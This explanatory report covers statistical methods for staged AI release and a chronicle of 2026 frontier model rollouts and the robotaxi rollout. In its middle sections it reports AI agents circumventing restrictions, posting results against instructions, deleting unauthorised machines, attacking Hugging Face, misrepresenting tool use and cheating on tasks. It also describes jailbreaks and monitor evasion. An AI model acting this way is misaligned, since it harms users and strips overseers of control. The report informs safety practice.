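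| Hospital C | old | old | old | new |

In a stepped wedge trial, every site, such as a hospital, eventually receives the system, and only the order is random (Brown and Lilford, 2006, *The stepped wedge trial design*). Comparing hospitals with and without the system in the same month keeps the benefit of randomisation. Comparing one hospital before and after the change is riskier, because results might have improved that year for other reasons.

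*AI-Assisted Chest X-Ray Interpretation in Resource-Limited Settings* plans a trial of this kind across Brazil, with cities as the sites. The design is more acceptable to clinicians because every city eventually gets the software, and it suits a country that could not install the software everywhere at once. *Five questions to consider before conducting a stepped wedge trial* says that if the main aim is to measure an effect, delaying the system at some sites is ethically justified only if there is real doubt about its benefit. If the rollout has to be gradual anyway, randomising the order gives better evidence than most studies without randomisation. A developer that starts in the easiest places loses this advantage, because good early results may be due to the places rather than the system.

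If a system is easy to switch off, a trial can also compare the same sites with and without it. In a British trial of software that detects fractures, described in *Systematic assessment of the medical utility of radiology and diagnostic Artificial Intelligence*, three groups of hospital sites will switch the software on and off in alternate months for six months. Each group will be randomly assigned to start with it on or off. Doctors may carry habits from one month into the next, which could distort the comparison.

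### How many uses a trial needs

Suppose that a system causes harm in a fraction p of its uses and that the uses are independent of one another. The chance that a single use is harmless is 1 − p, so the chance that n uses are all harmless is (1 − p)^n. The chance of seeing at least one harmful use is therefore:

1 − (1 − p)^n

| Uses in the trial | Harm in 1 use per 1,000 | 1 per 100,000 | 1 per 10 million |
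|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 63% | 1.0% | 0.01% |
| 10,000 | over 99.9% | 9.5% | 0.1% |
| 100,000 | over 99.9% | 63% | 1.0% |
| 300,000 | over 99.9% | 95% | 3.0% |
| 1,000,000 | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | 9.5% |

The same formula gives an upper bound on the rate of harm when a trial finds none. Statisticians usually set this bound at the rate p that would have a 5% chance of producing no harm in n uses, so (1 − p)^n = 0.05. Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) ≈ −2.996. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so the 95% upper bound is about 3/n. This result is called the rule of three.

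After 10,000 harmless uses, the rate of harm could still be as high as 1 in about 3,300. For a system with 100 million uses a day, that would mean 30,000 harmful ones. After 300,000 harmless uses, that upper bound falls to 1 in 100,000, or 1,000 harmful uses a day.

A single case is informative only if the harm would not have occurred without the system. If 1% of people suffer some problem anyway and the new system raises this to 1.1%, the developer has to compare two groups. The number of people needed in each is:

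n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)]/(p₂ − p₁)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two rates, 1.96 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5%, and 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. With rates of 1% and 1.1%, each group needs about 160,000 people. The developer would then expect 1,600 cases with the old system and 1,760 with the new one. Chance alone typically moves this difference of 160 by about 58 in either direction, so the difference is large enough to stand out. Detecting a rise to 1.2% would require about 43,000 people per group, and detecting a rise to 2% only about 2,300.

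Small stages are also inefficient for measuring effects. If a share q of users gets the new version and everyone else serves as the comparison group, the variance of the estimated effect is proportional to 1/[q(1 − q)], which is smallest when q is one half. A stage with 5% of users needs more than five times as much total traffic as an even split to measure an effect equally precisely.

Xu and colleagues recommend using the early stages only to guard against serious faults. LinkedIn's teams had been spending about six days on a 5% stage, nearly as long as on a 50% stage, often because they were waiting for a statistically clear result. Xu and colleagues advise moving to an even split as soon as the risk looks small, then staying there for at least a week, because a single day's data over-represents the heaviest users. In their example, a change reduces revenue by 1%. A two-week trial with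 10% of users would not reveal the loss, but a two-day trial with half of them would. The longer trial would also lose more revenue, because it exposes the equivalent of 1.4 days of full traffic to the change instead of one.

### What a small stage saves

Suppose people use a system 100 million times a day, one use in 100,000 harms someone, and everyone harmed reports it immediately. The developer raises an alarm after ten reports and takes two days to investigate and withdraw the system.

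| | 1% stage | Full release |
|---|---|---|
| Uses per day | 1 million | 100 million |
| People harmed per day | 10 | 1,000 |
| Time until the tenth report | 1 day | 14 minutes |
| People harmed before the alarm | 10 | 10 |
| People harmed during the two-day response | 20 | 2,000 |
| Total harmed | 30 | 2,010 |

Ten people are harmed before the alarm in either case, so the small stage reduces harm only during the delay between the alarm and the response. If the developer could withdraw the system within an hour of the alarm, full release would harm about 52 people instead of 2,010. A fast rollback can therefore replace much of the protection that a small stage provides. Where rollback is impossible, as with downloaded weights, the limit on the first stage matters far more.

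The small stage must also last long enough for the alarm to go off. After twelve hours at 1%, the developer would expect five reports, and there is only about a 3% chance that the ten needed to trigger the alarm have arrived. A developer who expanded the release at that point would carry the fault into the next stage.

### What weakens detection

Many people who are harmed do not report it. If only one in ten does, the 1% stage takes ten days on average to produce ten reports, and the total harmed rises from 30 to 120. At full release, it rises from 2,010 to 2,100. A one-week stage would then have only about a 17% chance of raising the alarm. Some users never learn that the advice was wrong, and may even rate it highly. Reviewers who check a random sample of uses can find harm without relying on complaints, if they can recognise it.

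A large number of uses may also come from a small number of people. Suppose one person in 100,000 has a certain medical condition, and the system harms these people every time they use it. If 3,000 people use the system 100 times each, the trial has 300,000 uses but only a 3% chance of including anyone with the condition, whereas the formula for independent uses would give 95%.

Clustering can cause false alarms as well, because one person's repeated bad experiences look like many separate pieces of evidence. In Uber's data, Zhao and colleagues found that treating every observation as independent raised the false-alarm rate. To correct for this, they divided users at random into ten parts, recalculated the result with each part left out in turn, and used the variation among the recalculated results to estimate the uncertainty. With this correction, hourly tests over a week gave false alarms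 in fewer than 5% of their simulated comparisons between identical versions.

Checking the data repeatedly also causes false alarms. A conventional test with a nominal 5% false-alarm rate achieves it only if the developer runs the test once, after collecting a planned amount of data. If the developer runs it ten times at even intervals, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 19%. Lindon and colleagues simulated 100 trials in which the two versions were identical and tested the results after every new pair of observations, up to 5,000 pairs. Two conventional tests gave false alarms in 64 and 57 of the trials, while the sequential test they propose gave none.

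With sequential tests, a developer can check the results as often as it likes. Johari, Pekelis and Walsh (2015), in *Always Valid Inference*, developed such tests for people who continuously monitor A/B tests. One common version calculates how many times more probable the data would be if the groups differed than if they did not. If the groups do not differ, this ratio behaves like the money of a gambler who starts with $1 in a fair game and cannot borrow. The gambler has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching $20, so a test that raises an alarm only when the ratio reaches 20 has at most a 5% chance of ever giving a false alarm. *Anytime-Valid Inference in Conjoint Experiments* (2026) confirms this in simulated surveys. When the data were tested after every ten respondents, conventional methods gave far too many false alarms, while the sequential method's false alarm rate stayed below 5%.

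Sequential tests need more data to detect small effects than tests that analyze the data only once. After 5,000 observations, the margin of error in Netflix's sequential method is about twice as wide as in a comparable one-time test, so it needs roughly four times as many observations to reach the same precision. The sequential test can still stop early for a large fault, which is usually the most urgent kind.

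Some measures also vary during the day. Error counts, for example, rise in the evening because more people are using the system. If the two groups are the same size and the versions are equally reliable, each error is equally likely to come from either group at any hour. *Anytime-Valid Inference for Multinomial Count Data* (2020) provides a sequential test for such counts that allows for changes in overall traffic.

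### Forecasting rare behaviour from small samples

A developer can test a language model by giving it the same request thousands of times, which is impossible with patients or drivers. The answers vary because a model usually chooses each word partly at random. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) tested five small open models on 313 harmful requests. Llama-3.1-8B's single most likely answer was harmful for 1.6% of the requests. When the model answered each request 10,000 times, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of them.

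Generating so many answers takes a lot of computation, so Angell and colleagues use importance sampling. They alter the model's internal activity to make harmful answers more common, then correct for the change. If the altered model is 1,000 times as likely as the original to produce a particular harmful answer, that answer counts as one-thousandth of a case. With 500 answers, they could estimate probabilities of around 1 in 10,000, whereas 500 ordinary answers would have had only a 5% chance of including even one harmful answer. Across their tests, the method needed 10 to 20 times fewer answers than ordinary sampling. It requires access to the model's internal workings, which developers have but most outside testers do not.

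In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) instead use a small set of requests to predict the worst result in a much larger set. They estimate the probability that each request will produce the unwanted response, then look at how the highest of these probabilities grows as the number of requests increases. Suppose that the highest probability is 1 in 10⁶ among 100 requests and 1 in 10⁴ among 1,000. The exponent has shrunk by a third, from 6 to 4, and the method assumes that it will do so again with every tenfold increase in requests. The forecast is then about 1 in 460 for 10,000 requests and 1 in 60 for 100,000. In practice, they fit this trend to the ten highest probabilities in the sample.

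"Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors" tests a method that uses a small sample of requests to forecast the highest probability of a harmful response to any request in a larger set. The tests used Anthropic's Claude models and computer-generated requests for instructions for making dangerous chemical and biological substances. When 900 requests were used to forecast the highest probability among 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the measured value. Across all sample sizes, 72% were that close, and 34% were too low. Most of the tests measured the probability of one particular harmful sentence, which is easier to calculate than the probability of any useful instructions. The larger sets were at most 1,000 times the size of the samples and contained the same kind of request, whereas real users may change what they ask once they discover what works.

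*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) describes how outsiders who can only send prompts and read answers can estimate how often a model behaves in rare ways. The method generates random prompts, keeps those with the most extreme responses, creates variations on them, and repeats. If each step keeps the most extreme tenth, three steps reach behaviour with a probability of 1 in 1,000. With as few as 200 prompts, the method could estimate how often a model would produce excessively long answers. Because the prompts come from an artificial distribution, Eshra and colleagues warn against reading the results as rates in real use.

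Progress in finding examples of rare behaviour has been uneven. *PosteriorBench* (2026) compares methods of training a model to generate realistic examples of another model's unwanted behaviour. None of the earlier training methods beat a simple baseline, which collects real examples by ordinary sampling and trains the original model on them. When the behaviour is very rare, collecting those examples requires a large number of samples.

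### Replaying past conversations

OpenAI has tried to predict how a new model will behave by replaying conversations that people had with an older one. This resembles a silent trial on past cases. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) take real ChatGPT conversations from which OpenAI has removed identifying information, cut each off after a user's message, and have the new model write the next reply. Another model then checks the replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as hateful content or deceiving the user about the use of a tool. After the release, the researchers apply the same checks to real conversations with the new model to test the forecast. They analysed about 1.3 million conversations from four releases between August 2025 and March 2026.

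One advantage of replaying conversations is that the model is unlikely to treat them as tests. When asked to tell tests from real use, GPT-5.2 classified at least 98.9% of conventional tests as tests, but only 5.4% of real conversations. The rate for replayed conversations was much closer to the rate for real ones.

When the frequency of a kind of prohibited content changed by at least half, replay correctly predicted whether it would rise or fall in 12 of 13 cases (92%). OpenAI's usual tests, which use prompts that had caused trouble before, were right in 7 of 13 (54%). For GPT-5.4, the researchers fixed their final forecasts after the release but before looking at the results. On average, these forecasts were no more accurate than assuming each rate would stay the same as for the previous model. Replay was more useful when rates changed substantially, beating that assumption in 8 of 11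 such categories.

The largest forecasting error involved "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched for information. Williams and colleagues predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies from GPT-5.4, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. They attribute the error mainly to differences between the replay software and the live system. They estimate that without such differences, every forecast for GPT-5.4 would have been within a factor of about 2.5 of the real rate.

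Replay is harder for agents that edit files and run programs, because each result depends on the state of a computer. Letting an unreleased model act on live systems could cause the harm that the test is meant to predict. Williams and colleagues instead had another model simulate the tools' responses, with access to the original session, the code and records of earlier tool use. A judge based on GPT-5.4 was shown a real and a simulated session and asked to pick the real one. It chose the simulated one 49.5% of the time, about as often as by guessing. When the simulating model lacked the extra information, the judge chose the simulated session only 11.6% of the time.

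Outside researchers can replay public conversations to forecast a model's behavior. Forecasts based on 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a collection from 2023 and 2024, were wrong by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for forecasts based on OpenAI's recent private data. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* presents replay as a supplement to the company's existing safety tests.

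A larger replay can reveal rarer behaviours. Williams and colleagues checked about 700,000 real replies for new kinds of misbehaviour after GPT-5.4's release, and assumed that they would notice any kind that appeared at least ten times. A behaviour that occurs once in 70,000 replies would appear ten times on average, but could easily appear less often by chance. They therefore set their threshold at twice that rate, about 1 in 35,000 or 0.00286%, and found no new kinds above it. A failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations would have a 9.5% chance of appearing in a replay of one million.

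A replay also covers only the new model's next reply in a conversation that someone had with its predecessor. It doesn't show how the user would have responded, and old conversations don't include requests that people will make only after they learn what the new model can do.

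## How frontier models are released in stages

Replaying old conversations cannot show what a model will do when it works alone for hours or days, so the developer eventually has to let people use it. Frontier models usually go first to the company's own employees, then to selected outside organisations, and finally to the public. In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic published detailed accounts of these steps, including occasions when they had to withdraw access.

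### Use by the company's own staff

In May 2026, OpenAI announced that an unreleased model had disproved the unit distance conjecture, a claim by the mathematician Paul Erdős about how many pairs of points on a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. The company had designed the model to work alone for very long periods, and some employees were using it under monitoring. In July, OpenAI reported that when the model met a restriction, it often kept trying and sometimes found a way around it, whereas earlier models would stop and return to the user.

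OpenAI's tests had not revealed this behaviour, partly because the tests suited models that work for shorter periods. Many safety controls for AI assistants also check one action at a time, either blocking it or asking the user for approval. During a long session, a model can take many steps that each look acceptable but together lead to a result nobody would have approved.

OpenAI paused access and built new tests from the failures. It found that its models became worse at retaining instructions as a session went on, and trained the new model to retain them better. It also built a monitor that reviews the whole session. If the model appears to be getting around a restriction, the monitor can pause the work and alert the user, who can let the model continue if the alarm was false.

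Before restoring access, OpenAI replayed a small set of past episodes in which the model had misbehaved, with the new safeguards in place, to see whether the monitor would catch the failures. The safeguards caught "considerably more" of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged all the ones they missed to be low-severity. In one missed case, the model issued a command that would have stopped every process it had permission to stop on a machine. The command timed out, so it was partly luck that it did no harm.

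OpenAI then let a limited group use the model again and saw no serious evasion of the safeguards in the several weeks before its July account. The episode is good evidence that limited use can reveal failures that tests miss, but weaker evidence that the repairs worked. The replay covered known failures, so it could not show how the monitor would handle new ones. OpenAI also acknowledged that the model does not always repeat an action when staff run the same episode again, so a single uneventful replay may be due to chance.

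Developers sometimes go ahead with a release despite unwelcome findings at this stage. Before releasing GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI simulated the model's behaviour in employees' coding sessions and compared it with that of its predecessor, GPT-5.5. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) grades unwanted actions from 0 to 4. Level 3 covers actions that a reasonable user would probably not expect and would strongly object to, such as turning off a monitoring system or deleting stored data without permission. The simulation predicted that Sol would take such actions more often than GPT-5.5, and monitoring of real internal use showed an increase of similar size. In one case, an employee had authorised the model to delete three virtual machines. It could not find them, so it chose three others without asking and ran a destructive clean-up on those.

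OpenAI judged that such actions were still rare and released the model, although internal use had confirmed a forecast that it would behave worse in this respect than the old one. The company had seen no level 4 actions, which would form part of a broader plan against the user's interests. It responded to the worse behavior with a warning and further research, and advised people who use the model for long coding tasks to supervise its work.

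Restricting a model to employees limits who can give it instructions, but not where its actions take effect. OpenAI had told the long-running model to report a result only on the company's internal messaging system. The result was a faster way to train a small language model in a public contest, where entrants were instructed to post their work openly. The model followed the contest's rules and got past a restriction on outside access to post the result. OpenAI quickly closed the submission, but other participants had already seen it, and six later record entries cited it. One of those came from Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7, which another company was testing on the contest.

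Other outside effects have been more serious. In July 2026, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. About 700 of some 1,200 supposedly isolated agents joined the attack, according to *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (August 2026) by the evaluator METR. In *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026), Anthropic reported that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, including some run by US government agencies. Anthropic called the impact minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

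### Mythos Preview and a head start for defenders

Anthropic's best-known trial with outside partners began on 7 April 2026. Its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, was very good at finding vulnerabilities, which are software flaws that attackers can exploit. Anthropic reported in *Project Glasswing* (2026) that the model had found thousands of serious vulnerabilities within a few weeks, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One, in the security-focused operating system OpenBSD, was 27 years old. Another, in video software, was in a line of code that automated testing tools had run five million times without detecting the flaw.

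Through a programme called Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to 11 launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain important software. The partners would use it to find and fix flaws in their own systems before other developers had similar models. Anthropic did not plan to make Mythos Preview generally available, but it hoped eventually to release equally capable models widely, once it had safeguards that could block their most dangerous outputs. It planned to try new safeguards first on a less capable model.

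The restriction's main purpose was therefore to give defenders time. Willison (2026) supported it for that reason in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*. In *Five Reasons Anthropic Kept Its Cybersecurity Breakthrough Invite-Only*, Carvão (2026) called the restriction a departure from how companies had previously released proprietary frontier models.

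Over the next six months, Anthropic and OpenAI changed access to their strongest models several times:

| Date in 2026 | Change in access |
|---|---|
| 7 April | Anthropic opens Mythos Preview to about 50 organisations |
| 2 June | Anthropic invites about 150 more |
| 9 June | Anthropic releases Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 to a few Glasswing partners |
| 12 June | Anthropic withdraws both from everyone after a government order |
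| 26 June | The government lets some US organisations use Mythos 5 again; OpenAI opens GPT-5.6 to about 20 customers |
| 1 July | Fable 5 returns worldwide |
| 9 July | OpenAI makes GPT-5.6 generally available |
| 6 October | Anthropic offers vetted security professionals three levels of access |

Anthropic published its first results on 22 May in an update also titled *Project Glasswing* (2026). By then, the company and its partners had found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities of high or critical severity. The network company Cloudflare alone had found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them rated high or critical, and its team thought the model raised fewer false alarms than human testers.

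Anthropic had also used the model to scan more than 1,000 open-source projects, which often depend on volunteers. The model rated 6,202 of the flaws it found as high or critical in severity. Security researchers, mostly from outside firms, checked 1,752 of these. About 91% were real flaws, and 62% were as severe as the model had estimated. If the 62% share holds for the rest, the scans had already found nearly 3,900 severe vulnerabilities.

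Repairing the flaws was much slower. Anthropic had reported 530 severe flaws to the software's maintainers, who had patched 75. A severe flaw took two weeks to patch on average, and some maintainers asked Anthropic to report flaws more slowly because they could not keep up. At 75 patches every six and a half weeks, the estimated 3,900 flaws would have taken more than six years to patch. Anthropic expected many more patches soon because the software industry usually allows 90 days for a repair before anyone publishes the details, and that period had not ended. It also thought it had missed some patches that maintainers made without announcing them.

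The most useful thing Anthropic learned from the preview was that finding flaws was no longer the slow part of defenders' work, and it decided to shift its support towards reporting and repairing them. The value of a head start depends on these repairs, as in *The Oracle's Gambit*, and far more flaws had been found than repaired in the first six weeks.

The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, gave a lower repair rate of about 6%, or 97 patches for 1,596 reported flaws. Anthropic's figures come to 14% because they cover only severe flaws, which maintainers seem to have patched first. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, the security expert Bruce Schneier found it odd that so few flaws had been patched. He called the project a fantastic public relations move, denied that Mythos was better than other models at finding vulnerabilities, and objected that Anthropic was asking people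 to trust it without giving details.

Anthropic said that publishing details of a vulnerability before it was fixed would help attackers, but the delay also prevents outsiders from checking most of the results until later. Some evidence of Mythos Preview's ability came from other organizations. According to Anthropic, the UK's AI Security Institute found that it was the first model to complete both of the institute's simulated cyberattacks from start to finish. While testing the model, Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in one version of its Firefox browser, more than ten times as many as it had found with Claude Opus 4.6 two versions earlier.

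### Who gets in early

Much of the early access went to a group of Big Tech and cybersecurity firms (Nolan, 2026). Anthropic had a reason to start with them, because a flaw in widely used software endangers everyone who depends on it. But large firms already have security teams and can act on what they find faster than volunteers can. Anthropic reports that business customers used one of its public models to patch more than 2,100 vulnerabilities in the three weeks after it launched a security product for them. It attributes the speed largely to these companies repairing their own code. The comparison with 75 open-source patches is rough, since not all of the 2,100 vulnerabilities were severe.

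Anthropic responded to the imbalance with money and wider access. It had committed up to $100 million in usage credits to the programme and $4 million in donations to open-source security organisations. In June it invited about 150 more organisations from over 15 countries, some of them from industries with few members in the first group, such as power, water and healthcare (Anthropic, *Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026). The expansion brought the programme to about 200 members, but Anthropic accepted that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need the best available tools.

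Neowin reported that while Anthropic was restricting Mythos to a small group, OpenAI was opening GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version of one of its models for defensive security work, to thousands of developers. However, OpenAI's next such model, GPT-5.5-Cyber, began with a limited preview for people who protect critical infrastructure. Wider access helps defenders find and repair more flaws, but it also creates more accounts that an attacker might obtain or misuse. Neither company has published a comparison showing which approach helped defenders more.

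Restricting access to a small group is also less useful if competitors catch up quickly. On 2 June, Anthropic expected many other companies to have models as capable as Mythos Preview within 6 to 12 months. OpenAI announced the first rival on 26 June, 80 days after Glasswing began. *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) reported that the new model was competitive with Mythos Preview on one test of exploiting vulnerabilities, while producing about a third as much text.

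### The public release and withdrawal of Fable 5

On 9 June, nine weeks after Glasswing began, Anthropic released the successor to Mythos Preview as two versions of one underlying model. Fable 5, released to the public, had strong safeguards against use in cyberattacks, while Mythos 5, released to a small number of Glasswing partners, had fewer. A week earlier, Anthropic had written that neither it nor, as far as it knew, any other developer had yet built safeguards robust enough for such a public release. Anthropic had doubled the number of people working on safeguards in the month before the launch.

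The safeguards include classifiers, smaller AI systems that check requests and answers and block the dangerous ones. Anthropic set them to block many requests that were probably harmless, such as some routine security work, so that fewer dangerous ones would get through. It also required customers to let it keep their data for 30 days so that it could investigate attacks. Before the launch, US government testers, the UK's AI Security Institute and others had spent thousands of hours trying to get past the safeguards. Nobody had found a way past Fable 5's safeguards that worked across a wide range of requests, which is called a universal jailbreak. Most jailbreaks work for only one narrow kind of request.

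Three days after the release, the US government barred all foreign nationals from using either model. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it cut off everyone (Anthropic, *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, 2026). It could do this quickly because the weights were on servers it controlled. But a developer that cannot tell which users are still allowed access cannot go back to an earlier, smaller stage of release and has to withdraw the model completely. Glasswing partners also lost access to Mythos 5, though Anthropic's other models remained available.

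The order followed a report by researchers at Amazon, who had found a way to make Fable 5 identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic reported in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that less capable models could find the same flaws, and that every model it tested could produce the same demonstration. If so, attackers could have gotten the same help from other models when Fable 5 was withdrawn. Alex Stamos, a security expert at Stanford University, told reporters much the same after reviewing an analysis of Amazon's research, according to the Los Angeles Times.

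Anthropic objected that developers would have to stop releasing frontier models if a narrow jailbreak were enough to recall a product available to hundreds of millions of people. It accepted that governments should be able to block unsafe releases, but wanted a transparent legal process based on technical facts.

The dispute ended after Anthropic tightened its safeguards with a new classifier, which blocked the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time. The classifier also raised more false alarms during ordinary coding. When it blocks a request to Fable 5, a weaker model, Opus 4.8, answers instead. According to Anthropic, government researchers who tested the old and new safeguards agreed that they were extremely strong. The government lifted its restrictions on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day, 19 days after its withdrawal.

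Nobody had agreed beforehand how serious a jailbreak would have to be to justify a recall. Anthropic has since begun drafting a scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. It would score a jailbreak on how much an attacker gains beyond what existing tools offer, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much effort a real attack would take, and how easily others could learn the technique. If Anthropic's tests were right, the jailbreak Amazon found would score low on the first criterion. Anthropic promises to start countermeasures against the most severe jailbreaks as soon as it has confirmed their severity.

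### The GPT-5.6 preview

Two White House offices asked OpenAI to limit the initial release of GPT-5.6 to partners the government had approved. According to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026), this was the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch. A source told Axios that the reason was the model's "Mythos-like" capability. An executive order earlier that month had called for voluntary vetting of new models, but officials had not yet worked out how the vetting would work.

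*OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* (Roytburg and Nolan, 2026) reports that OpenAI sent the government the names of proposed customers and received feedback on them. The company complied but did not want this to become the normal process, because it kept the best tools from ordinary users, developers and people who defend computer systems.

The preview lasted 13 days. OpenAI wanted to learn whether its safeguards would stop misuse and whether they would interfere with legitimate work. A small group of trusted partners can help answer the second question, since they will notice when the system wrongly refuses or delays a request. Their use reveals much less about whether the safeguards stop misuse, because OpenAI and the government chose partners who were unlikely to attempt it.

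Some of the people who praised GPT-5.6 on its release ran AI software companies, and one of them had been testing it for months, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool* (2026). Such testers are not typical users. They are good at judging a coding tool, but they are less likely to encounter the problems of someone who asks the model about an illness or cannot tell when its answer is wrong.

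OpenAI had four private organisations attack its safeguards against misuse, starting on 3 June, more than three weeks before the preview, and continuing for over a month. Unlike real attackers, they could see the monitoring system's reasoning and decisions, which helped them look for weak points systematically. They concentrated on universal jailbreaks, because a serious cyberattack takes dozens or hundreds of exchanges with the model.

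In July, OpenAI's monitoring system caught 80.6% of cases in a difficult set of cybersecurity tests. If it caught each harmful step of an attack independently at that rate, an attacker would get five steps in a row past it only about 0.03% of the time. A universal jailbreak removes this protection, because the method that works for the first step also works for the rest.

OpenAI used a large amount of computing power to search for universal jailbreaks automatically. The best one it found at first succeeded in 10% of a set of hacking tasks, and in none after OpenAI strengthened the safeguards. But the UK's AI Security Institute found universal jailbreaks for cybersecurity tasks in every round of testing before the launch, often within hours. Some let the model complete long tasks such as finding vulnerabilities and developing ways to exploit them. OpenAI worked to block each jailbreak the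 institute reported, though the institute expected further testing to find similar ones. Like the private testers, the institute's staff had information that a real attacker would lack, so an outsider would probably need longer.

METR (2026) also evaluated Sol at the time of the preview. It tried to measure the length of software tasks the model could complete, but the result depended heavily on how it counted the model's attempts to cheat. METR detected cheating more often than in any other public model it had tested with the same setup. OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve METR's account before publication because METR had received sensitive information. This kind of arrangement gives outsiders better access to the model but leaves the developer some control over what the outsiders can tell the public.

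### What changed before GPT-5.6 went public

OpenAI made GPT-5.6 generally available on 9 July. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company had made "many changes" after discussions with the administration. OpenAI's documents show only part of what changed. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 Preview System Card* (2026) described the safeguards as sufficient for the preview period. The July card's summary added that OpenAI was taking a more conservative approach, and that Sol's cybersecurity safeguards blocked about ten times as much potentially harmful activity as those of earlier models. Because that figure doesn't compare the safeguards with the preview's, it doesn't show how much OpenAI tightened them during the 13-day preview.

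The monitoring system caught about the same share of difficult cybersecurity cases in July (80.6%) as in June (81.6%). But OpenAI added an option for users to retry blocked requests with a less capable model, and it promised to reduce the inconvenience as it learned from wider use.

It is hard to say how much of this was due to the preview. The outside attacks on the safeguards had begun earlier and would presumably have continued without it. The preview clearly limited how many people could use the model while that work went on. It can't have done much to prepare defenders, since 13 days is less than the average time maintainers needed to patch one severe flaw found by Mythos Preview, and only about 20 customers had access at the start.

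The two releases also show that the rules for stopping or widening a release were still largely unsettled by the summer of 2026. The government forced Fable 5 off the market over a narrow jailbreak, although nobody had reported a universal one. GPT-5.6 became generally available even though British government testers had found universal jailbreaks in every round of testing. OpenAI had worked to block those jailbreaks, and it argued that broad access would help defenders more than attackers because the model was better at finding and fixing flaws than at carrying out complete attacks. Anthropic had made a similar case for Fable 5, arguing that the model's safeguards reduced its risks to about the level of models already in use.

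### Vetted access after general release

After general availability, both companies continued to block sensitive functions for ordinary users but opened some of them to people whose identity and work they had checked. These programmes address a complaint from defenders, whose legitimate work often looks like an attack. For example, a security team may need to write code that exploits a flaw to prove that the flaw is real, and a classifier will often block the request.

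OpenAI's programme for security work is called Trusted Access for Cyber. Individuals can verify their identity and apply, and organisations can apply for their teams. Approved users get help with tasks such as analysing malicious software and checking that a patch works, but OpenAI still monitors them and does not permit the most dangerous requests. These users must turn on stronger account security to keep access to the most capable models, because anyone who took over such an account would get its extra permissions. A separate programme gives approved organisations more help with biological research.

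Anthropic began its Cyber Verification Program in the spring and reorganised it into three levels in October. Security teams apply for the level that suits their work, and members of Project Glasswing move into a level called Specialized Access. The program covers Claude Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5, Mythos 5.1 and new models as they come out. It separates when a model is released from what each user may do with it.

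Vetting has limits as a way to widen access gradually. A company can check that an applicant works in security, but not whether the applicant will later misuse what the model provides. Volunteers who maintain important software may find it harder to prove their credentials than employees of a large firm, even though the volunteers were the ones who had trouble keeping up with Mythos Preview's findings. OpenAI and Anthropic can learn from approved users whether the programme helps defenders, but they learn little about what would happen if everyone had the same functions, because approved users have specialised needs and work under looser restrictions.

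## Self-driving cars and clinical AI: staged use with measured outcomes

OpenAI and Anthropic had no agreed measure of harm to guide them when they widened and withdrew access to their models in 2026. Developers of self-driving cars and medical software are better placed because they can count crashes and missed diagnoses and compare the numbers with those for human drivers and doctors.

### From safety driver to open service

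A robotaxi company normally starts with an employee at the wheel who can take over. It then removes the employee, begins to carry passengers, and eventually charges the public for rides. In California, the Department of Motor Vehicles issues one permit for testing with a driver, another for testing without one, and a third for deployment. A company also needs approval from the state's Public Utilities Commission to carry paying passengers.

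Few companies get through all the permit stages. According to a paper from the California State Assembly, 36 companies held a permit to test with a driver and six had received one to test without a driver. Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, was the only company with a deployment permit.

Waymo began as a Google project in 2009 and opened its driverless service to the public in Phoenix in 2020. It has since expanded city by city. The DMV approved driverless operation in San Diego in November 2025, but Waymo still needed the commission's approval, CBS News reported at the time. In September 2026, Waymo began gradually admitting people who had signed up in San Diego, Denver and Tampa (Compton, *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*, 2026). Six weeks later, anyone in San Diego could download the app and order a ride (Waymo, *From the road*, 2026). In November,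 Waymo extended the San Diego service area north to La Jolla. By then it was operating in 15 cities (Los Angeles Times, *Waymo expands to Torrance, Manhattan Beach and other corners of L.A. County*, 2026).

### How many miles are enough

*Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016) calculates how far driverless cars would have to travel to show that they are at least as safe as human drivers. In 2013 there were 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles driven in the United States. By the rule of three, a driverless fleet would have to cover about 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that its fatality rate was no higher. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need about 12.5 years. Google's test fleet, which then had 55 cars, had driven about 1.3 million miles autonomously between 2009 and 2015.

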